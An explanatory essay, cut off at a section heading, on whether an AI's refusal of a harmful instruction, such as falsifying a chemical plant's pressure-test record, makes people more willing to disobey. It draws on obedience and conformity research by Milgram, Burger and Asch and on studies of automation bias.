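# Does an AI's refusal make people more willing to disobey harmful orders?

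## What exactly is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

AI systems sometimes refuse instructions. Suppose a manager at a chemical plant orders an employee to record a pass for a pressure test that nobody carried out, and the AI system they both use for safety records refuses to help. The employee can still open the record and type the false result herself. The refusal may make her less willing to do so. She may also ignore it, resent it, or feel that objecting is no longer her job. Psychologists have studied the human version of this situation since the 1950s by putting people under pressure from an authority or a group and watching what they do when someone else resists. Research on AI refusals is newer and more limited, and much of it does not measure the choice the employee faces.

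An *objection* is a statement by an AI or a person that an instruction is wrong, whether or not the speaker then carries it out. A *refusal* is declining to carry out the instruction, with or without giving a reason. The plant's software could do one without the other. It could warn that the entry would be false and then make it, or it could reply only that it cannot complete the request, which the employee might mistake for a technical fault.

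### Three roles for the AI

The AI may be a tool that refuses its user. In this case the employee gives the order, asking the software to make the false entry, and the software refuses. The refusal may only inconvenience her, because she can reword the request or type the figure in by hand.

The AI may instead be a co-worker that refuses while working beside a person under the same orders. For example, the manager tells an AI agent to alter the test log and tells the employee to sign it, but the agent leaves the log unchanged. Or the AI may be an adviser that has no part in the task but objects while the person does it, such as by showing a warning next to the form as she fills it in.

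The co-worker role comes closest to the classic experiments with a dissenting peer, meaning someone of equal standing who openly defies the order or disagrees with the majority. Those results are weak evidence about the tool role, because an employee who sees a colleague defy the manager learns that defiance is possible and what the consequences are, but she learns neither when a program refuses her own request. Studies of advisers may be better evidence about persuasion than about the courage people get from not being alone.

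### Compared with what?

To say whether the AI's objection makes the employee more or less willing to obey, we have to compare it with a specific alternative. The AI might have complied and written the false entry, or it might have said nothing. The plant might have had no AI at all, or a human colleague in the AI's place might have refused. Some invented figures show how much the answer depends on which alternative we choose. Suppose there are a hundred employees in each situation, and when the AI objects, 60 of the hundred falsify the record, by hand or through the software.

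| What the employee has beside her | Employees who falsify, of 100 (invented) | Effect of an objecting AI instead |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that complies | 80 | 20 fewer |
| An AI that says nothing | 70 | 10 fewer |
| No AI | 50 | 10 more |
| A human colleague who refuses | 20 | 40 more |

These numbers would support both the vendor's claim that its model's objections cut falsification by a quarter and the workers' union's claim that employees falsified less before the plant bought the software. Falsification could be lower in the "no AI" row than when the AI objects because an employee who used to check the tests herself may have left that to the software, and so know less about this test when the order comes. Or she may reason that the AI's objection is already on file and that hers would add nothing.

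An experiment has found a reversal of this kind, though it involved inattention rather than wrongdoing. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes how 80 undergraduates completed eight simulated flights, tracking a target while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. People with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 events out of 100, compared with 83.7 for people without it. But on the six events for which the aid gave no prompt, people with it missed 2.4 on average, compared with 0.2 for people without it.

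Psychologists attribute such results to *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output, or its silence, more weight than its reliability warrants. Skitka distinguishes omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the aid failed to detect it, from commission errors, where they follow the aid despite contrary evidence. Her participants also made many commission errors. They knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was not, yet they followed the aid an average of 3.9 out of the six times the two conflicted. Expertise reduces the effect but doesn't eliminate it. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when a suggestion they believed came from an AI was correct, and 46% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell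 from 80% to 20%.

The term has even entered legislation. The EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to stay aware of a tendency to over-rely on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, call that definition scientifically simplified because the bias has technical, psychological, social and normative causes. The legal wording also covers a system's output but doesn't mention its silence, which matters a good deal for the second row of the table. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, proposes the name "AI omission trust" for clinicians' habit of treating the absence of an alert as reassurance. If plant workers do the same, a silent AI makes the employee more likely to sign, which will partly explain why an objecting AI compares well with it.

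### What people say, what they do, and whether the harm happens

A study may ask people what they would do, watch what they do, or check whether the harm occurred. What people say they would do can differ greatly from what they do. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, asked 14 psychology students at Yale to predict how many of 100 Americans would obey an order to give another person the strongest electric shock on a machine. Their average guess was 1.2, and nobody guessed more than 3. In the experiment, 26 of 40 people gave that shock. The students were predicting how strangers would behave. People predicting their own behaviour have an added motive to flatter themselves, so a survey in which employees promise to stand by an objecting AI would be weak evidence that they would do so.

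Some experiments measure how people feel rather than what they intend or do. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 people into groups of three "seniors" and one "junior" and compared discussions with and without an AI that argued against the majority. The AI's counterarguments made the atmosphere more flexible and the participants more satisfied. When the AI also passed on the junior's private dissent as if it were its own, juniors contributed more but felt less safe. These findings are useful for understanding meetings, but the participants had no orders to obey or disobey.

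Whether harm occurs also doesn't depend only on whether the person obeys. The employee may refuse, and the manager may then enter the false result himself. Or she may be willing to enter it, but the record stays accurate because only the software has write access and it declines. An AI in the tool role could prevent a great deal of harm this way without changing anyone's mind.

### Milgram's shock procedure

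*Obedience* is doing what an authority orders. To measure it, Milgram recruited forty men aged 20 to 50 by advertising a study of memory and learning. They came one at a time to a laboratory at Yale, where each met a stern experimenter in a grey technician's coat and a mild-mannered man of 47 who was a *confederate*, an actor posing as an ordinary participant. The participant and the confederate drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the participant always got that part. The experimenter strapped the learner into a chair in an adjoining room, fixed an electrode to his wrist, and gave the teacher a real 45-volt shock as a sample.

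The teacher then read out pairs of words and tested the learner's memory of them. For each wrong answer, the teacher had to press a switch on a shock generator, going one switch higher every time. The generator had 30 switches, from 15 volts to 450 in steps of 15, with labels that ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and, on the last two, "XXX". It buzzed and flashed but sent the learner no current. The learner followed a set schedule of about three wrong answers for each right one.

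When a teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four scripted prods, always in the same order. He began with "Please continue", then said that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential, and finally, "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. Milgram called a participant obedient only if he went to 450 volts.

In the version Milgram published first, the learner pounded on the wall at 300 and 315 volts and then fell silent, and the experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. In that version, 26 of 40 men obeyed to the end, though many sweated, trembled or laughed nervously. In the better-known baseline, the teacher could hear the learner cry out, and 25 of 40 obeyed to the end. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014), which gathered the results of Milgram's many variations, notes that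 this rate was about 500 times what psychiatrists had forecast. The variations are compared with this baseline, including the one in which two fellow teachers rebelled and only 4 of 40 participants obeyed fully.

Critics have asked whether the participants believed the shocks were real. According to the British Psychological Society, Hollander and Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that Milgram's team recorded straight after the sessions, and found most participants sceptical that anyone had come to serious harm. A reanalysis in Scientific American reports that participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experimenter had assured everyone that the shocks could be painful but would cause no permanent damage. A participant could therefore believe the shocks were real and still doubt that they had seriously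 harmed anyone.

Why the obedient participants complied is harder to settle. Milgram thought that they had entered an "agentic state", in which they carried out another person's orders without feeling fully responsible. Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that they were committed to the scientific project and followed the experimenter because he embodied it. Critics of Milgram's account add that the polite prods generally worked, while the fourth, the only outright command, always failed. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (2025) supports Milgram's account, citing the participants' distress and an experiment in which obedience stayed just as high when the study was supposedly a marketing test. Recordings of the sessions also count against the idea that participants obeyed out of commitment to science. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal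 mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that Kaposi and Sumeghy found no fully obedient participant who followed the memory test's procedure throughout. These participants broke its rules in 48% of their shock sequences, compared with 31% among those who eventually quit, though stress alone might explain that. The reason people obey affects what an AI's objection could do. An employee who believes in the plant's mission might respond to an argument that the false entry betrays it, whereas one who dreads confronting her manager needs the confrontation to be easier.

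### Asch's line task and the two kinds of influence

*Conformity* is moving one's answer or behaviour towards that of a group of equals, without anyone giving an order. In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) showed two cards to a group of seven to nine male students in a classroom. One card had a single line. The other had three lines, one that matched it and two that differed by at least three quarters of an inch. The students called out which line matched, in the order of their seats. All but one were confederates, and the real participant sat near the end, so he heard most of the others before he answered. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the confederates all gave the same wrong answer.

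People who do this task alone err less than 1% of the time. Asch's 123 participants went along with the wrong majority in 36.8% of their choices, but that rate fell by about three quarters when one other person in the room answered truthfully. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the task with 210 people at the University of Bern and found a similar error rate of 33%, or 25% when they paid for correct answers. Most answers under pressure were still right, and about a quarter of Asch's participants never went along with the majority. The usual retelling underplays this, according to *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology.

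*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) distinguishes two reasons people follow a group. *Informational influence* is following others because one takes their behaviour as evidence of what is true or right. *Normative influence* is following them to gain approval or avoid disapproval. To separate the two, Deutsch and Gerard ran Asch's task with students who sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button. These students made an average of 5.9 errors in the majority's direction, compared with 7.1 face to face. When Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to the groups that made the fewest mistakes, the average behind the same partitions rose to 12.5. About half of these students spoke of an obligation to the others, although the prize was for accuracy.

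An AI's objection could influence the plant employee in two ways. She might take it as evidence that the entry is illegal, or she might not want to look bad in front of the AI. The second seems less likely. According to *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AIs at once, normative conformity to non-human agents is generally weaker, though it can increase when a robot looks or behaves more like a person. Normative conformity here would mean agreeing with the AI to win its approval. The employee may not care about that approval and still be glad she can point to the AI's refusal when she faces her manager.

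## How much does a refusing human peer reduce obedience?

Milgram's participants usually faced the experimenter alone. When two fellow teachers refused to continue, full obedience fell from 25 of 40 participants to 4. Decades later Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, repeated part of the procedure with a single confederate who quit early, and obedience hardly changed. The two experiments differ in several ways, and some of the differences affect what we should expect from an AI that refuses.

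### Two teachers walk out

*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reported the version with the two rebels, which was the seventh he ran and is listed as Experiment 17 in his 1974 book. One participant and three confederates, all men, came to the laboratory for what the experimenter called a study of group teaching and punishment. A rigged draw made one confederate the learner and the other three men teachers, who sat in front of the shock generator. Teacher 1, a confederate, read out the word pairs. Teacher 2, also a confederate, announced whether each answer was right, and the participant, as Teacher 3, pressed the switches.

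Both confederates cooperated up to 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. Teacher 1 then told the experimenter that he did not want to go on because of the learner's complaints. The experimenter insisted, but Teacher 1 moved to a seat in another part of the room, and the participant had to do the reading as well as give the shocks. After the 210-volt shock, Teacher 2 refused too, saying he was "not willing to shock that man against his will", and moved to the opposite corner, leaving the participant alone at the generator. The experimenter told the participant it was essential to continue, and both confederates stayed in the room while he decided.

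Thirty-six of the 40 participants refused at some point. Full obedience fell from 62.5% in the baseline to 10%, a drop of 52.5 percentage points. With only 40 people in each version, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35 to 70 points. The size of the drop also depends on the baseline. Haslam and colleagues, who checked the counts against Milgram's handwritten data sheets, list two versions that differed only in the actors who played the learner and the experimenter. In one, 26 of 40 participants obeyed fully, and in the other, 20 of 40 did. Compared with the lower figure, the rebels still reduced full obedience by 40 points.

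Four of the participants who refused clearly acknowledged the influence of the two confederates who rebelled. One said he hadn't thought of stopping until the confederates put the idea in his mind, and another said he hadn't wanted to seem callous to men who had already refused. Most of the participants who refused denied that the confederates had been the critical factor, but 21 more people refused in this version than in the baseline, so at least some of those denials were probably wrong. An employee who says that an AI's objection made no difference to her may also be wrong.

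### Two teachers urge him on

Milgram also ran the opposite version, in which the two confederates pressed the participant to follow the experimenter's directions. In that version, 29 of 40 participants went to 450 volts, four more than in the baseline. This 10-point rise could easily be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 30.

The version with obedient colleagues helps separate the effect of rebellion from the effect of being in a group. It had three teachers, as the rebel version did, while the baseline had only one. Obedience was no lower with obedient colleagues than in the baseline, so company alone can't explain why obedience collapsed when the colleagues rebelled. The rebels reduced obedience by 62.5 points compared with obedient colleagues, ten more than compared with no colleagues.

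We can use Milgram's data to compare a rebel with no colleague at all or with one who urges obedience, but not with one who stays quiet. None of the versions that Haslam and colleagues list has the participant pressing the switches beside colleagues who do their own jobs and express no view. In the chemical plant, the equivalent would be the AI that says nothing.

Rebels changed the behavior of far more participants than obedient colleagues did. This is partly because the obedient colleagues had fewer people to sway, since 25 of 40 participants already obeyed in the baseline. But pressure from two obedient colleagues won over few, if any, of the other 15. The most likely reason is that the obedient colleagues only repeated what the experimenter was already saying, whereas the rebels showed the participant something new, that someone could refuse without anything bad happening.

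Another of Milgram's versions suggests that colleagues have little influence when the authority isn't giving orders. Three teachers, the participant and two confederates, each proposed a shock level, and the group had to use the lowest. The confederates went first and always proposed an increase, but only 7 of 40 participants ended up at 450 volts. The participant could hold the shocks down by proposing a lower level, without defying anyone in charge. An AI that goes along with a harmful plan may likewise add little pressure to comply, whether or not a manager has ordered the plan.

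### What the pooled analysis adds

Haslam and colleagues combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment, in which 43.6% of the 740 participants obeyed fully. They coded each version on 14 properties, such as how close the learner was and whether the experimenter gave direct orders. They used logistic regression to estimate how each property changed the odds of obedience (the number of people who obey divided by the number who refuse), with the other properties held constant. Group pressure to disobey cut the odds to about a twelfth (coefficient −2.49, p < .001). Only letting participants choose the shock level, without direct orders, had a larger effect. Pressure to obey had a coefficient of 0.78, which was not quite statistically significant (p = .052).

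The first result is weaker evidence than a sample of 740 people would usually provide, because only 40 of them saw the two rebels. Those 40 were in the only one of the 21 versions that involved group pressure to disobey. The other 700 people help to estimate what would have happened without rebels.

The coefficient does let us check the simple comparison. Only one version included rebels, so the model has to reproduce exactly that version's result of 4 people obeying and 36 refusing. The natural logarithm of those odds is −2.20. Adding back 2.49 to remove the rebels' effect gives log odds of 0.29, or a predicted obedience rate of about 57% in an otherwise identical session without rebels. The pooled estimate of the rebels' effect is therefore a drop of about 47 percentage points, a little less than the 52.5 we get from the baseline alone.

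Pooling can't correct faults in the original sessions either. Haslam and colleagues had no measure of how many participants believed the set-up was real, and they note that Milgram thought some versions were hard to take seriously. Tape recordings also show that the experimenter often went beyond his four scripted prods. If he put less pressure on participants after two teachers had quit, or if the two departures made participants suspicious, some of the drop in obedience isn't due to the rebels' example. Neither seems likely to account for 40 or 50 points, but nobody can rule them out from the counts.

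### Burger's single, early rebel

Ethics boards made Milgram's procedure almost impossible to repeat. Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, repeated part of it by ending every session at 150 volts. He screened volunteers for signs that they would find it too stressful and repeatedly told participants that they could leave at any time and keep their $50. He kept the full shock generator in view and used Milgram's four prods. Elms (2009) called the study the first published attempt at a close replication in the United States for several decades, but questioned how far it replicated Milgram's work.

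In Burger's base condition, the participant was the only teacher, and 28 of 40 people (70%) were willing to go past 150 volts. In the other condition, the participant first watched a confederate act as the teacher. The confederate stopped at 90 volts, before the learner had asked to be released, and the participant took over. In this condition, 19 of 30 people (63.3%) were willing to go past 150 volts. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .74).

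| Who was with the participant | Obeyed | Share | What counted as obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram: nobody | 25 of 40 | 62.5% | Going to 450 volts |
| Milgram: two teachers who urged obedience | 29 of 40 | 72.5% | Going to 450 volts |
| Milgram: two teachers who quit, at 150 and 210 volts | 4 of 40 | 10% | Going to 450 volts |
| Burger: nobody | 28 of 40 | 70% | Being willing to pass 150 volts |
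| Burger: one teacher who quit at 90 volts | 19 of 30 | 63.3% | Being willing to pass 150 volts |

In Burger's experiment, obedience was 6.7 percentage points lower with a refusing peer, with a 95% interval running from a fall of about 29 points to a rise of about 16. This doesn't show that the peer had no effect, because an experiment with groups of this size would miss a true fall of 20 points more often than it would detect one. A similar experiment would probably report no significant difference even if an AI's refusal persuaded one employee in five to refuse as well, which most people would consider a large benefit.

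But the interval excludes an effect close to Milgram's. The smallest effect that fits his data is about 35 points, and the largest that fits Burger's is about 29. Chance in one sample is therefore an unconvincing explanation for the gap, and some difference between the two procedures must have mattered.

### Why 150 volts and 450 volts are different measures

Burger chose 150 volts because it is a turning point in Milgram's data. In *Identifying Systematic Disobedience in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, Packer (2008) combined data from eight of Milgram's experiments and found that people were most likely to stop at 150 volts, when the learner first asked to be released. About 37% of those who disobeyed stopped there, compared with about 11% at 315 volts, the next most common stopping point.

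Participants in Milgram's experiment who passed 150 volts usually continued to 450, the maximum. *Reflections on “Replicating Milgram” (Burger, 2009)*, by Arthur Miller, reports that 82.5% of participants (33 of 40) passed 150 volts in the version most comparable to Burger's. Of those 33, 26 (79%) continued to 450 volts. Miller is critical of much else in Burger's study but finds the 150-volt cut-off convincing, and it seems a reasonable substitute for the full procedure when people face the experimenter alone.

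The 79% rule works much less well when there are rebels. In Milgram's version with two rebels, four people finished, so under the rule about five would have passed 150 volts and only one would have stopped after that. Yet the participants Milgram quoted from this version include men who stopped at 165, 210 and 315 volts. Passing 150 volts clearly didn't commit people to finishing once their colleagues had begun to leave.

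The timing of the rebellions explains why. Milgram's first rebel quit only after the 150-volt shock. If Milgram had stopped where Burger did, each participant would have seen only one colleague refuse and had one chance to follow him. Instead, each participant had 20 more switches to press and could change his mind at each one, while the learner's protests grew louder and, after 210 volts, two men who had refused sat in the room. Milgram's 52.5 points measure the effect over that whole period, while Burger's 6.7 points measure the effect on a single early decision.

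Miller thinks the two studies shouldn't be compared directly, partly for this reason. That seems right for the sizes of the effects. But it would still be odd if a refusing peer made no difference at 150 volts and a large difference later, since people are most inclined to stop at 150 volts anyway. The different endpoints probably explain only part of the gap.

### One rebel or two?

Burger had expected participants to be torn between the experimenter and the learner, and to act on even limited evidence that refusing was acceptable. When they didn't, he suggested that one refusal was too little evidence, and that the norm would have been clear if they had seen ten people out of ten refuse. Miller agrees that the rebel probably wasn't forceful enough, but thinks fewer than ten refusals would be needed.

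This has some merit. Two people who quit separately, each for the learner's sake, are harder to dismiss than one, who may be squeamish. Participants who face the experimenter alone also don't know how common refusal is, so those who disobey could think they are the only ones. Miller combined the results of 16 versions of Milgram's experiment and found that 324 of 540 people, or 60%, had disobeyed at some point.

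We can't tell from Milgram's experiment whether the second rebel was essential. Some participants left soon after the first rebel, and one who quit at the same moment said he had already been thinking about it. Others stopped at 210 volts, when the second rebel refused, and one of them said the idea came from "the other two". But the learner's distress had also increased by then, so we can't attribute all the later refusals to the second rebel. In Asch's line task, a single truthful partner was enough to reduce conformity, though the pressure came from equals and nobody was giving orders.

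### Before or after the first shock?

Burger's rebel had less influence than Milgram's, even though Burger tried to make refusal easier by introducing him before the participant had given any shocks. Milgram's participants had already given ten by the time anyone rebelled. Stopping at that point implies that some of the earlier shocks were wrong, which plausibly makes it harder to stop. Burger's weaker result suggests that this isn't the main obstacle to refusing.

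An early rebel may have less influence because the participant doesn't yet see a reason to stop. In Milgram's standard script, the learner only grunts at 75 and 90 volts. He first shouts that the shocks are painful at 120 volts, and he demands to leave at 150. In pilot studies where the learner made no protest at all, Milgram found that virtually everyone continued to the highest shock. Packer found that disobedience tracked the learner's request to be released, not his escalating expressions of pain. Milgram's rebels quit after that request and could point to it. Burger's rebel quit before it, so the participant had to remember the rebel's example and apply it later to a situation the rebel had never faced.

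The order of events may have weakened the refusal's effect in another way. After the confederate quit, Burger's participant had to take his place. Anyone who agreed had already decided once to carry on despite the refusal, and stopping at 150 volts would have meant reversing that decision. Milgram's participants took on extra work when their colleagues left, but they had been giving the shocks from the start.

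Miller offers a different reason why the early stage might matter. He suspects Burger's participants weren't in enough moral conflict to look for a way out. Burger had screened out the people most likely to become upset, and he ended the session before the point at which Milgram's participants showed the greatest strain. Burger published nothing about his participants' emotions, so the idea is hard to check directly. The stopping rates count somewhat against it, however, because without a rebel, 30% of Burger's participants stopped by 150 volts, compared with 17.5% in the version of Milgram's experiment that Miller uses.

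The repeated assurances about leaving may matter more. A rebel shows people that they can quit and that nothing terrible will follow. Burger had already told his participants this several times and promised that they would keep the money, so the rebel may have had less to teach them. But in the fourth prod, the experimenter tells participants that they have no other choice, which contradicts those assurances. Miller points out that it isn't clear which message participants believed.

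### Open defiance or a quiet exit?

Milgram's confederates objected as well as refused. Each gave the learner's wishes as his reason, resisted the experimenter's attempts to change his mind and then crossed the room. Burger's participants saw a refusal with much less of an objection. Burger deliberately made his confederate's withdrawal less dramatic, and it came too early for the confederate to cite any demand by the learner to be released.

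A participant who sees a confederate leave quietly might conclude that he was nervous, bored, or worried about his own reaction, none of which would imply that giving the shocks was wrong. An explicit reason probably helps, but neither experiment isolates its effect, because the confederates who objected aloud were also more numerous and came later.

An AI's refusal will often resemble that of Burger's rebel more than Milgram's, even when the AI gives a reason. It usually comes when someone first makes the request, before the employee has done anything herself. There is usually only one AI, and it can't get up and watch her from elsewhere in the room. If the manager then asks her to type in the false result by hand, she is taking over a task that someone else has just refused, as Burger's participants did. An AI agent would be closer to Milgram's Teacher 1 if it had worked with her on the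 test log for an hour, then stopped and said that the next entry would be false.

### Separating the explanations

Each of these explanations fits the two results, and several may be true. Milgram's and Burger's studies differed in the number of rebels, when and how they quit, and the endpoint, so comparing the studies can't show how much each difference contributed. An experimenter would have to vary these factors separately. For example, one group could see a rebel quit at 90 volts and another see the same rebel quit at 150, with half of each group hearing him give a reason and half seeing him leave without one.

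Such an experiment would need many more people than either study used. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in obedience from 70% to 50%, it would need about 93 people in each group, whereas Burger's groups had 40 and 30. It would also have to let participants continue for some time after the rebel left, because Milgram's results suggest that some people take a while to follow. The 150-volt limit makes that difficult if the rebel waits until the learner asks to be released.

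The Utrecht studies, which Miller describes as an important conceptual replication of Milgram, tested obedience without a shock generator. Meeus and Raaijmakers thought that electric shocks were an archaic form of violence and that modern orders more often require people to cause psychological harm, so they ordered participants to make stressful remarks to a person taking a test for a job interview. They also tried several of Milgram's variations. Miller cites their work, along with Milgram's and Asch's, as evidence that seeing someone defy social pressure has a powerful effect, which makes Burger's result the exception.

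The Utrecht task is also closer to the chemical plant case than Milgram's experiment is. An employee who falsifies a pressure test does harm through ordinary office work and never hears anyone cry out. Milgram's rebels could point to a man in the next room demanding to be released, but a colleague who refuses to sign a false record has to explain who might get hurt.

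## Why does an ally free people to refuse, and which allies work?

A colleague who refuses may convince the plant employee that the order is wrong, or he may just spare her from facing the manager's anger alone. An AI could probably do one of these more easily than the other, so what we should expect from it depends on why human allies work.

### Milgram's seven explanations

Milgram thought his two rebels influenced the participant in seven ways. Four concern what the participant learned from them. It may never have occurred to him that he could defy the experimenter until the rebels did it. Their example also suggested that defiance was a natural reaction. He couldn't have known this on his own, because he couldn't tell whether other people refused or whether he would look bizarre if he did. The rebels confirmed his suspicion that it was wrong to shock a man against his will. They also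 showed him that almost nothing happened to people who refused.

The other three concern his position in the room. The rebels stayed after they quit, so they could disapprove of each further shock he gave. The three teachers had shared responsibility for the shocks, and when two of them withdrew, it fell to him alone. Finally, the experimenter lost some of his power by failing to make two people obey.

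Milgram didn't test these explanations separately, but some have more support than others. Participants' remarks support the explanations that the rebels gave them the idea of stopping and that they didn't want to look callous to the rebels. But few participants can have needed the rebels to tell them that something was wrong. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority* reports that recordings of the sessions show many participants trying to help the learner by stressing the correct answers or reading them louder. People who do that already have doubts but lack confirmation, or an example of someone acting on the same doubts. The explanation about responsibility has some support from another of Milgram's versions, in which a confederate pressed the switches, the participant did only supporting tasks, and 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end.

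An ally also shares the disapproval that comes with refusing, an explanation Milgram left out although many people would think of it first. When two people defy a manager, he divides his attention between them, and neither is the only one being difficult.

### One truthful partner

Asch's line task separates some of these explanations, because nobody in it gives orders or gets hurt. Asch reported his first experiments in which the participant had a partner in a 1951 paper, also available in an abridged Lithuanian translation, Ašas (2024), *Grupės įtaiga asmens sprendimams*. In the main experiment, 50 students each faced a unanimous majority, and 32% of their answers were wrong in the majority's direction. Asch then changed one thing at a time, using new participants for each version.

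| Who else answered truthfully | Errors towards the majority |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 32% |
| Another real participant | 10.4% |
| A confederate, throughout | 5.5% |
| A confederate who joined the majority midway | 28.5% after he switched |
| A confederate who left the majority near the end | 8.7% after he switched |

In the version with another real participant, Asch put two unsuspecting students in each of six groups, in the fourth and eighth seats. The confederate also sat in the fourth seat, and probably helped more because the participant always heard a correct answer before giving his own. A real participant could give in, and the one in the fourth seat had to answer before hearing from his ally. With only six pairs, though, some of the difference could be chance.

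Other accounts give different figures for the partner's effect. *Conformity*, by Adetula, Adetula and colleagues, gives an error rate of 5% with a partner, which matches the result for the confederate who was truthful throughout. Asch's 1955 article reports that errors fell by about three quarters, a figure that combines the results for both kinds of partner.

Having a truthful partner reduced errors by much more than shrinking the majority by one person would. In Asch's 1955 experiments, participants' error rate was 37.1% against seven opponents and 35.2% against six, so removing one person from the majority should reduce errors by about two percentage points. Turning that person into a truthful partner reduced them by more than 26 points.

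How a partner helps depends on why people were giving in. In his 1951 paper, Asch sorted the participants who followed the majority at least half the time into three groups. A few came to see the wrong line as the right one. Most saw the lines correctly but decided that their own eyes must be at fault. The others knew the right answer but couldn't bear to look inferior by standing out. A partner gives the second group some evidence that they are right, and the third group no longer has to stand out alone. One student who followed the majority in 11 of 12 rounds said he would probably have changed his mind if the others had shown any doubt, but they had sounded so sure.

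An ally probably helps more by providing evidence about the right answer than by making dissent less embarrassing. Deutsch and Gerard separated people with partitions, which removed much of the embarrassment of disagreeing, but errors fell by only about a sixth. Asch's truthful confederate reduced them by more than four fifths. The comparison is rough, since the two experiments differed in other ways and a partition doesn't remove every wish to please the group. Still, if allies helped only by making dissent less embarrassing, it is hard to see how they could have reduced errors so much more than near-anonymity did.

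These results don't apply neatly to someone under orders. Asch's partner broke a group's unanimity, but Milgram's baseline had no group, only one experimenter. In Asch's task, a single opponent of equal standing had almost no influence, and the error rate was 3.6%. If only the plant manager wants the false entry, his influence comes from his position, and breaking a consensus won't remove it. Asch's partner is a better model for an office in which four colleagues have already signed and the employee wonders whether she has misunderstood the rules. Asch also found that majorities had more influence when the situation was less clear, and it is much harder to tell whether a missing pressure test will hurt anyone than to judge the length of a line.

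### Partners who switch sides, leave or arrive late

People who had stood up to the majority with a partner did not keep doing so without him, though Asch had expected them to. In the version Asch described in 1955, the partner answered correctly for six rounds, and 18 of 27 participants never gave in during those rounds. When he then joined the majority, errors rose abruptly to about the level of people who had never had a partner.

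The 1951 paper left open whether participants gave in because they were alone or because their partner had abandoned them. Asch later separated the two by having the partner leave the room. To avoid suspicion, he announced beforehand that the partner had an appointment with the dean. Errors rose after the partner left, but less than when he switched sides, so the switch itself caused some of the errors. A likely reason is that a partner who switches, unlike one who leaves, appears to have changed his mind, which gives the participant evidence that the majority is right.

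Gaining a partner late had a more encouraging effect. The participant first faced a unanimous majority alone, then one of its members began answering correctly near the end. Participants who had held out against the majority kept holding out. Those who had been giving in became much more independent, though they still gave in more often than the others. Asch had the impression that people find it painful to reverse a decision to yield because it means publicly admitting they were wrong, so some keep yielding just to look consistent.

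An employee who has already signed three false records is in the same position, with more to lose by admitting it. But after the partner arrived, the error rate was 8.7%, far below 32%, so having given in before didn't stop most people from changing course, just as it didn't stop most of Milgram's participants.

### Does the ally have to be right?

An ally can reduce conformity even when he is obviously wrong. In one version of Asch's experiment, the majority chose a moderately wrong line and one confederate chose an even worse one. Participants had no reason to trust the dissenter's judgment, yet their errors fell to 9%. Apparently it was enough to see that the others could disagree, even when the ally gave no useful evidence about the right answer.

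A dissenter who was less wrong than the majority helped less. When the majority chose the worst line and he chose the one in between, errors fell by about a third according to the 1955 article, though Asch's 1951 paper calls the fall insignificant. The kind of error changed more than the number. With this dissenter present, 75.7% of errors were moderate, compared with 42% when the majority was unanimous. Many participants evidently moved to the dissenter's position rather than to the correct answer. A colleague who suggests recording the missing pressure test as "provisionally passed" could similarly make a worse lie less likely and a milder one more likely.

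In a 1971 experiment by the psychologists Vernon Allen and John Levine, one member of the group wore very thick glasses and complained that he couldn't see the lines well. He then gave the right answers, siding with the participant against the majority. Conformity still fell, though by less than it did with a supporter whose eyesight was good. The difference reflects the value of an ally's judgement, and the remaining effect must come from something else, such as having company or learning that one may disagree.

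But in related experiments, Allen and Levine found that a dissenter who was even further from the truth than the majority freed people to give their own answers only on questions about what they saw. On questions of opinion, participants needed someone who shared their view. Whether to obey a harmful order is partly a question of fact, such as whether a pipe will burst, and partly a question of opinion about what is right. So an employee who objects because workers could be burned may get little help from a colleague who refuses because the form is in the wrong format.

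A lone dissenter may not be taken seriously. Asch reversed his usual arrangement by placing one confederate, who gave wrong answers, among 16 real participants. The participants laughed at him. When three confederates gave wrong answers, the same kind of majority became serious and treated them with much more respect. The majority knew these dissenters were wrong, so the result applies best to an ally who objects when nothing is the matter. Unlike the 16 participants, an employee who shares the ally's doubt is looking for support.

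### Sincere and assigned dissent

All of Asch's and Milgram's confederates were acting on instructions, but the participants believed they were sincere. It is hard to know from these experiments how much of the confederates' influence would have remained if Milgram's experimenter had announced that he had told Teacher 1 to quit.

The closest evidence comes from research on devil's advocates, people assigned to argue against the group whatever they believe. In work published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, and her colleagues compared sincere dissenters with people playing three versions of this role. None of the versions worked as well as sincere dissent, which led people to produce more ideas, and more original ones, about the problem.

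One explanation is that a sincere dissenter takes a risk by disagreeing, which suggests he has a reason. He might also change his mind, so the group has cause to find out what that reason is. A devil's advocate is assigned to disagree, so nobody can persuade him to stop, and the group can listen to him without wondering whether he is right.

However, Nemeth's team measured thinking, and none of their participants had to decide whether to obey an order. Assigned dissent might still give people the idea of refusing, even if it doesn't make them think harder. Milgram's first explanation was that defiance may not have occurred to the participant. If that is right, the participant only needs to see someone else defy the order.

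### When people resent the one who refuses

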